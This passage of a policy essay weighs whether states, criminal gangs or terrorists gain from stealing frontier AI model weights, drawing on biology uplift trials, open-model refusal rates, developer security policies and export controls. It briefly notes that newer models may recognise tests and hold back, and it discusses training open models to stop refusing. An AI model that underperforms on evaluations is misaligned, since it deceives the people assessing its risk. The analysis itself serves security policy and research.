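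The exception is an employee who can already access the weights and shares the terrorists' aims. That person might have a high chance of success, and a small group could rent the servers to run the model. But such employees must be extremely rare. Terrorists are more likely to get a frontier model after someone else steals and publishes it.

### Models are good at answering questions

Most evidence about whether models help would-be attackers comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer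 design and coding tasks with either models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet.

The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the participants weren't using the models' full ability. Stealing a stronger model is less useful to someone who can't fully use the one they already have.

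The participants used publicly available models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost 90 percent reported little difficulty getting information that could be used to cause harm, despite the safeguards. Companies have since strengthened some of those safeguards, but the result suggests that using hosted models was a serious alternative to stealing weights at the time.

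Good answers from a model don't necessarily lead to a working weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) distinguishes between the help models give with information, which is large, and the help they give with the whole process, which is small and uncertain. Help with the whole process has not risen steadily from one model to the next. One possible reason is that newer models recognise some trials as tests and hold back, which would make the trials understate what they can do.

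### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of practical help, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the techniques.

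The trial used models without the companies' safety filters, so the participants had roughly what a thief would have had. This makes it a reasonable test of how much a stolen mid-2025 model would have helped someone who already had internet access.

Access to AI models made little difference that the trial could detect. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, though chance could explain that gap. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

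The result is weaker evidence against uplift than it first appears, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent of people with models and 12 percent of people without to finish. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also got further through the tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

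The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain a laboratory and materials, two of an attacker's main problems, because the researchers supplied both. A model might help someone plan how to get them, but it could not supply them.

### How much was the models' fault?

One explanation for the low completion rates is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If that was the main obstacle, a smarter model would not have helped much. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models' frequent bad advice was another obstacle. Its team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

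They looked closely at a task that required a plan made on a computer before any work by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical stage was therefore about 41 percent, not the 21 percent that the original count implied.

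If the models had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That probably overstates the effect of better advice, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, the models' mistakes seem to have reduced the number of successes considerably.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift. Much of that improvement has probably reached open-weight models too, since GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by only about six months overall.

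### What free models know about biology

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much harm an attacker could do with it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and let it browse the web. The model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Few terrorists could do that kind of training, so the test probably overestimated what most of them could do with the model. But it covered only one model, and open models have improved a lot since.

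The widest comparison of newer models comes from Reflection AI, which ran 13 open-weight models on four written biology tests. The expert scores in this table are Reflection's reference points for each test and come from people who answered without AI.

| Subject of the test | Expert reference | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
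| Practical virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human viruses | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

On the last test, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, so even the weakest was well above the expert reference score. The experts had answered only questions in their own fields, which should have helped them. But a high score doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through months of work.

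Closed models don't seem to be far ahead of open-weight ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. Newer closed models have not obviously widened the gap. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct step up in biology. SecureBio had access to a version with no biological safeguards, so refusals alone can't explain that result.

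Present evidence suggests that *v*, the extra value of a stolen model, is small for a would-be bioterrorist. But these tests might miss some differences that matter. Two models that both outscore the experts on written questions could still differ in how well they detect a beginner's misunderstandings.

### Twenty people and one high score

Reflection also tried to measure how much open models help real people. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave Beam to ten of them and Kimi K3 to the other ten. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus that once caused a pandemic. Nobody did any laboratory work, and a specialist marked the plans against 14 criteria.

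Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with K3, but one person who scored 56 earned about 85 percent of the K3 group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices with biological weapons.

That conclusion goes too far. Reflection included no group without a model, so it could not measure how much either model helped. The one high score also matters more than the median of zero, because a terrorist group needs only one member who can use a model well. If one novice in ten could reach such a score with Beam, a group of ten novices would still include nobody who could about 35 percent of the time. The trial therefore can't show that Beam is safer than K3, but it does suggest that most people with no scientific education would fail at the planning stage, even with a good free model.

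### A free model that answers more readily

Many open models rarely refuse requests, so an attacker who wants to avoid refusals may not need stolen weights. In July 2026, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several closed American models sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered far more often than the American models, and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer could have scored as high as a right one.

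The test also favored the American models, because CAISI left their providers' filters on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the refusals trained into the model. A thief would not get those filters, so the results can't establish that stolen American weights would refuse more often than GLM-5.2. For someone asking dangerous questions, though, the results show that a free model is more useful than hosted access to the American models.

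Reflection found a similar pattern in a test of 398 questions that a model ought to refuse. Ten of the 13 open models refused at most 36 percent of them. Beam refused 65 percent, and a model called Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent. Their higher refusal rates would hardly delay a determined attacker, who could use a different model or train Beam to stop refusing.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks and reported that the model refused none of them. Those tasks also had legitimate uses, which may explain why the model refused CAISI's questions more often.

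### The argument over hands-on skill

People who think open models already give terrorists whatever AI can offer tend to make two claims. One is that terrorists mainly lack skill and materials, so no model helps much. The other is that models do help, but free ones are good enough. Reflection relied on both when it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", citing real-world barriers to misuse and the wide availability of comparable models. The claims have different implications for whether anyone should publish a model like Beam, but if either is true, a terrorist gains almost nothing by stealing a closed model.

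Others think that a sufficiently good closed model would add a great deal to what attackers can get from open models. A model that could reliably diagnose a failed experiment, for instance, might replace the experienced colleague whom a lone attacker lacks. If open models were not that capable, keeping the closed model's weights secret would still protect the public, even if open and closed models scored about the same on written tests.

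In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) challenge the first claim. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, but they think the simplest route to a biological weapon requires only basic skills.

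The laboratory trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill that the researchers had expected to be harder. But hardly anyone completed the full sequence in eight weeks, even though the researchers had already taken care of the materials. Jia and colleagues are probably right that laboratory skill is a weaker barrier than many people assume, but it still seems to be a substantial one for someone working alone.

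Their argument is also weaker support than it might seem for the claim that closed weights protect the public. If beginners can learn basic skills by practising, they don't need a frontier model to teach them. A much better model would mainly help with the expert judgement that takes years to develop, and Jia and colleagues doubt that the simplest attacks require such judgement. So even if laboratory skill is a weak barrier, a stolen model could still add little.

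Current evidence suggests that these attackers would gain little from stealing frontier weights. Open models score close to closed ones on biology tests. No published trial has found a threshold that only closed models have crossed, but none has looked for one directly.

### A trial that could settle it

The most useful experiment would be a larger version of the laboratory trial, with participants split into three groups. The first would have only the internet, the second would also have the best open model with its refusals removed, and the third would instead have the best closed model without its safeguards. As before, participants would work with a harmless virus.

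If people with the closed model did much better than people with the open one, withholding the weights would give real protection. If both groups did equally well and beat the group with only internet access, models would be helping, but open ones would be good enough. If all three groups did about the same, skill would be the limiting factor, at least for the models and tasks in the trial.

Such a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6 percent in one group to 12 percent in another. Three groups would come to more than 1,000 people, about seven times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. If better models or more time raised the completion rates to 15 and 30 percent, about 120 people per group would be enough.

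Researchers could run a cheaper test than a full trial by giving today's open and closed models the questions that participants asked in 2025 and counting the mistakes in the answers. A full trial would be more urgent if the closed models made far fewer mistakes than the open ones. If they made about as many, there would be less reason to think that stolen weights could help a novice much.

The choice of participants would also matter, because a terrorist group might recruit someone with a biology degree, who could spot bad advice that a complete beginner would follow. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much the models helped, but they could check this only for growing cells, because the other tasks had too few successes.

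### Security rules written with terrorists in mind

AI companies' safety policies often focus on protecting model weights from non-state attackers. One reason is that a novice or small group probably gains more from a model's advice than a state with a weapons programme, which already employs biologists. There are also many more potential attackers of this kind, and a company can stop most of them without the national-level defences needed against a leading intelligence service.

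Anthropic followed this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, but its policy required them unless it could establish that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier such trials were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

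Bengio and colleagues found that several other developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests also could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 standard as a way to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. The previous standard guarded the weights only against opportunistic theft, while ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. In the same month, Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, though it still covered ordinary employees. The exception matters here because an employee is a terrorist's most plausible route to a frontier model.

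Google DeepMind argues in its September 2025 framework, as quoted in Zhang's survey of 12 developers' policies, that the people who would gain most from help with such weapons are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of a crime syndicate. On that view, moderate security is enough to keep terrorists from stealing the weights themselves. This is more convincing than treating terrorists as skilled thieves, but it doesn't account for a more skilled thief passing the weights on to them.

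By April 2026, when Zhang did the survey, some policies also described better-equipped attackers. Anthropic's policy from that month covered people with basic technical backgrounds and, for new kinds of weapon, moderately resourced teams with expert support. Meta's covered everyone from small cells with little skill to well-resourced groups of experts. OpenAI's policy, from April 2025, still included novices with a basic relevant background. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe the attackers they had in mind.

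Open-weight models weaken the case for these rules, but how much depends on the model and the attacker. Guarding Opus 4's weights no longer does much to keep dangerous knowledge from terrorists, because open models have since overtaken the closed models of its time. Guarding a new model could still matter if it crossed a threshold that no open model had reached, but only until an open model caught up, perhaps several months later. It would matter more against an expert-backed team than against a lone novice, because the team could make fuller use of a better model and might be able to hire good hackers.

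Closed and open developers also use different tests of what is acceptable. Anthropic's rules are based on what a model can do, regardless of what is already freely available. Reflection rates a model "Limited" if it adds no material risk relative to comparable open-weight models, so once one company has published a dangerous model, the next can publish an equally dangerous one and still call the added risk limited. The least cautious company able to publish a comparable model therefore determines how long a closed developer's security keeps a dangerous ability from terrorists.

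## What would raise or lower the incentive to steal

The answers so far assume that companies will keep publishing open models a few months behind the best closed ones. That could change, and a longer lag would affect some attackers much more than others. The table uses the same invented state and gang as the earlier example, but with open models a year behind instead of four months.

| | State | Criminal gang |
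|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Extra value per year, *v* | $2 billion | $5 million |
| Cost, *c* | $100 million | $1 million |
| Net gain with a 4-month lag | $100 million | a loss of about $983,000 |
| Net gain with a 12-month lag | $500 million | a loss of $950,000 |
| Chance of success needed to break even with a 12-month lag | 5 percent | 20 percent |

Tripling the lag raises the state's net gain fivefold, because the theft costs the same either way, but the gang still loses nearly all its money.

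A longer lag is most likely to change the decision of an attacker close to break-even. If its theft succeeded, the rich ransomware group described earlier would gain $60 million for each year of lead. Each attempt would have a 10 percent chance of success and an expected cost of $5 million, including retaliation. The group would therefore lose $1.5 million on average if free models were seven months behind the frontier, and gain $1 million if they were a year behind.

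If useful free models took longer to arrive, a would-be bioterrorist would mostly wait longer, because theft would still be a worse plan than waiting. In the earlier example, someone who needed 18 months to prepare had an 89 percent chance of getting a useful free model in time. If the average wait doubled from eight months to 16, that chance would fall to about 68 percent.

If open-weight models fell further behind the frontier, the effect on China's incentive to steal would depend on the cause. If Chinese companies built equally good models but stopped publishing them, their government could still get them, so a theft would be worth no more to China than before. Russia and Iran, however, would lose access to new Chinese models. If a chip shortage held the companies back, China would fall behind too, so it would have more to gain from American weights but fewer chips to run them on.

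### Will companies keep publishing?

In mid-November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the leading American models, but did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg. Most large Russian models started from earlier Qwen weights, so Russian developers would soon be affected if Alibaba stopped publishing its best models' weights.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that how many companies go the same way will depend on money. Many people want open models, but a company needs a way to make money from publishing them. Lambert expected Chinese labs to have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, with the effects appearing in their models three to nine months later. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, noted that DeepSeek had reportedly just raised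 $15 billion, so at least one lab looks safe for now.

A company that is short of chips also has a reason to publish its model weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. A chip shortage could therefore slow Moonshot's research while making the company more eager to publish the models it produces.

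### What Beijing and Washington might do

The Chinese government could raise the incentive to steal by stopping its companies from publishing model weights. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters had to start registering some transfers the same day. Stan, relaying a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gives the draft's limits for large models as 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or capabilities ranked among the world's top ten. The limits would therefore cover the open models that most reduce the incentive to steal, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

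So far Beijing seems to want to control these releases more than it wants to end them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal includes simplified licences for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public. According to the account Stan quoted, DeepSeek and MiniMax have already obtained permission to publish. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing was showing that it could shut off the supply but was not doing so yet.

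Open-weight models might fall behind frontier models faster in hacking than in general ability. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the draft controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. If Chinese companies had to remove those abilities before publishing model weights, a spy service outside China could still use an up-to-date free model for translation but would have to rely on an older one for hacking.

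Chinese models could also become targets if China limits foreign access to them. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported that officials and companies had discussed penalties for leaking or stealing the restricted technology. A Russian service that could no longer download the best Chinese models might try to steal them, although that would risk offending China, which Russia relies on for chips.

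Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the US administration might ban leading Chinese models, and that the Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese labs on its trade blacklist. DW also reported that President Trump had threatened to block American access after Kimi K3 appeared. A ban would mainly hurt American businesses, since a Russian spy or a ransomware gang could still download the weights abroad. But over time, Chinese labs that lost American customers might have less reason to publish their weights.

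In July, Lambert's *6 months to live for open models* (2026) warned that policy could make open models permanently second-class. Almost five months later, Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon had all published new open models. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will act only after a serious attack, then panic and ban open weights. Lambert thinks bans can't work in practice, because training a model close to the frontier is cheap compared with deploying one widely, so some other country would train one and publish it.

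Both predictions could come true if one country passed a ban that barely affected the supply of open models. A joint American and Chinese ban would reduce it more, since companies in those two countries make most of the best open models. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September but have not announced such a ban. If they did pass one, criminals would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind as closed models improved.

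### The chip rule

An American rule on chips could slow Chinese developers even if they all want to keep publishing their models' weights. Export controls limit sales of the best American chips to China, so Chinese companies rent them in data centres outside China. The rule aims to close this loophole, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

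The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already provide this much have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

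The rule mainly affects training. Its threshold would not stop anyone from running a stolen model, since 16 chips can hold one as large as K3. The rule also deletes an export category for AI model weights, created by a 2025 rule that the Commerce Department had already decided not to enforce. American companies will not need licences under that category to keep closed weights in foreign data centres, where a state may find them easier to steal.

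The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports what unnamed people familiar with the companies expect. Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has already missed its November date, and the rule could delay it until 2027.

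A longer interval between releases lengthens the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last, because the lag grows daily until the next release:

**average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases**

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. If Moonshot published an equally close model every six months, the average lag would be about five months, and if it published one a year, about eight. The extra three months would be worth about $150 million to the invented state. This is roughly an upper limit on the effect of Moonshot's delay alone, because the calculation treats Moonshot as the only supplier and ignores smaller updates. K3.1 Pro arrived only about three months after K3.

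In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would give the invented state a net gain of $350 million.

The contribution of American defences against distillation is harder to judge. One of The Business Times' sources blamed them for part of GLM-5.5's delay, whereas Lambert had argued that changes in distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. One late model does not disprove that. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times its size. If that is true, better design is making up for some of the missing chips.

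The chip rule and the defences against distillation both make China's domestic alternative worse, which increases its incentive to steal American weights even though stealing them has not become easier.

### How much other suppliers help

Open models from other countries would reduce the effect of a Chinese slowdown. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Commey's acquisition rates can be used to estimate how much this helps. Suppose the state can expect three suitable open releases a year, two from different Chinese companies and one from a Western company. The last column uses the earlier formula, N = *p* × *v* / (λ + ρ) − *c*, with the same discount rate of 0.35.

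| What happens | Releases per year, λ | Average wait | State's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 3 | 4 months | $79 million |
| One Chinese company halves its pace | 2.5 | 4.8 months | $111 million |
| Both Chinese companies halve their pace | 2 | 6 months | $155 million |
| Both Chinese companies stop | 1 | 12 months | $344 million |

Trouble at one Chinese developer changes little, but the chip rule affects all of them at once. The table also understates how long the state would have to wait for an American or French model that matched the one it stole, because Ergo was already 175 days behind the frontier when Amazon published it. Lambert expects American open models to regain popularity from early 2027, citing Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron, but they could be widely used without being close to the frontier.

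### A more valuable target at the same lag

The state's gain could reach $500 million even if open models stayed four months behind publicly released closed models. If a company used a new model internally for eight months before releasing it, a thief who copied it on the first day of internal use would have it a year before open models caught up.

Governments can cause such delays. In June 2026 the United States restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and OpenAI's public rollout of GPT-5.6 was also late. Chen and Soni reported that these events increased demand for GLM-5.2 before the United States lifted its restrictions on Anthropic. Chinese open models were already popular, and Fortune (2026) found that Chinese companies had made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers. Most customers who lose access to a closed model can switch to one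 of these, but a state that needs the closed model's extra ability can't, so a stolen copy is worth more the longer the public release takes.

Restrictions on hosted models can also raise the incentive to steal. In the earlier example, a free model was worth $3 billion a year to the state and the stolen one $5 billion. Suppose the state can also use a hosted model worth $4 billion. Theft then adds only $1 billion a year and, with a four-month lead, just breaks even. If the provider blocks the abilities the state was using, the free model becomes its best alternative again, and theft nets $100 million. Providers may be right to impose such restrictions, but they need to guard the weights better when they do.

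Faster progress also makes a lead of the same length worth more. If closed and open models both improved twice as fast, and the extra value to the state doubled as a result, a four-month lead would net the state $300 million instead of $100 million. Faster progress would also favour thieves who already have a way into the company.

Better free models could even encourage some thefts by making them easier. Banerjee considered a theft by activists very unlikely, but thought that weak groups might manage one if AI heavily favoured attackers over defenders. The invented gang's chance of success is far below the 20 percent it would need, and AI companies can defend themselves with better models than the gang can download. Still, a free model that was very good at hacking would reduce a thief's potential gain while increasing its chance of success.

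### Selling or leaking a stolen model

Groups that can't steal a model might buy one from somebody who can. The buyer avoids the risk of a failed operation. A state is a more credible seller than a gang because it can let the buyer try the model on the state's servers, and it may have traded weapons or technology with the buyer's government before. A state that couldn't justify stealing a model for its own use might steal one if an ally had promised to buy a copy.

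Selling a stolen copy would be much more lucrative if free models lagged further behind. To a government that would gain $2 billion a year from the model, a copy sold after two months is worth at most about $330 million if free models are four months behind, and up to $1.67 billion if they are a year behind.

The thief still has strong reasons to keep the model to itself. Each buyer would get the same advantage, might resell the file, and might reveal the theft. Exposure would bring the diplomatic damage and tighter security that Banerjee expects.

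These reasons weaken as the stolen model's lead over free models shrinks. A model that free ones will soon match is worth little to the thief, but publishing it could still take revenue from the American company that made it. A state in open conflict with the United States might not mind the diplomatic consequences, or might publish through a supposed activist group and deny involvement. A heavily sanctioned state might prefer to trade a copy for chips or weapons.

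The model could also leak by accident. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA, and within weeks North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack. A stolen model could likewise spread further, because the developer could not protect the thief's copy.

A leak would matter more to everyone else if fewer free models were available. Suppose a stolen frontier model has a 5 percent chance of leaking each year, and an equally good free model takes eight months to arrive on average. Adding the two rates gives an average wait of 7.7 months, only slightly shorter than without the leak. If open releases stopped, most criminals and terrorists could get such a model only through a leak. They would have about a 14 percent chance of getting one within three years, and that chance would depend almost entirely on how well states guarded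 the models they had stolen.

Commey distinguishes the day a model becomes public from the day a particular group can use it. Legitimate hosting companies would probably refuse to run a stolen model, so a lone attacker without servers would have to wait for a criminal host or for someone to distil the model into a smaller one.

### Signs to watch for

Any of these events would be a reason to redo the estimate for the attackers it affects:

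- Moonshot or Z.ai launches a flagship model and still hasn't published the weights months later. *L* rises, though less for China than for others.
- China's final export rules keep its most capable models at home. *L* rises for every attacker that relies on downloading them.
- An American company reveals that it used a model internally for many months before release. *L* rises for anyone able to steal from inside the company.
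- An open model passes a test that only closed ones had passed, such as building a working exploit for Chrome. *v* falls for that task.
- A provider withdraws an ability, or a whole country's access, from its hosted models. *v* rises for attackers who were relying on them.
- Intruders reach the servers where a leading company keeps its weights. *p* is higher than it seemed. If outside testers confirm that a company can withstand a typical intelligence agency, *p* falls.
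- A government is caught stealing weights. *c* rises if the punishment is severe and falls if nothing much happens.
- A closed model's weights appear online. For anyone who can run them, *v* drops to zero for that model, and *p* for the company's next one needs another look.
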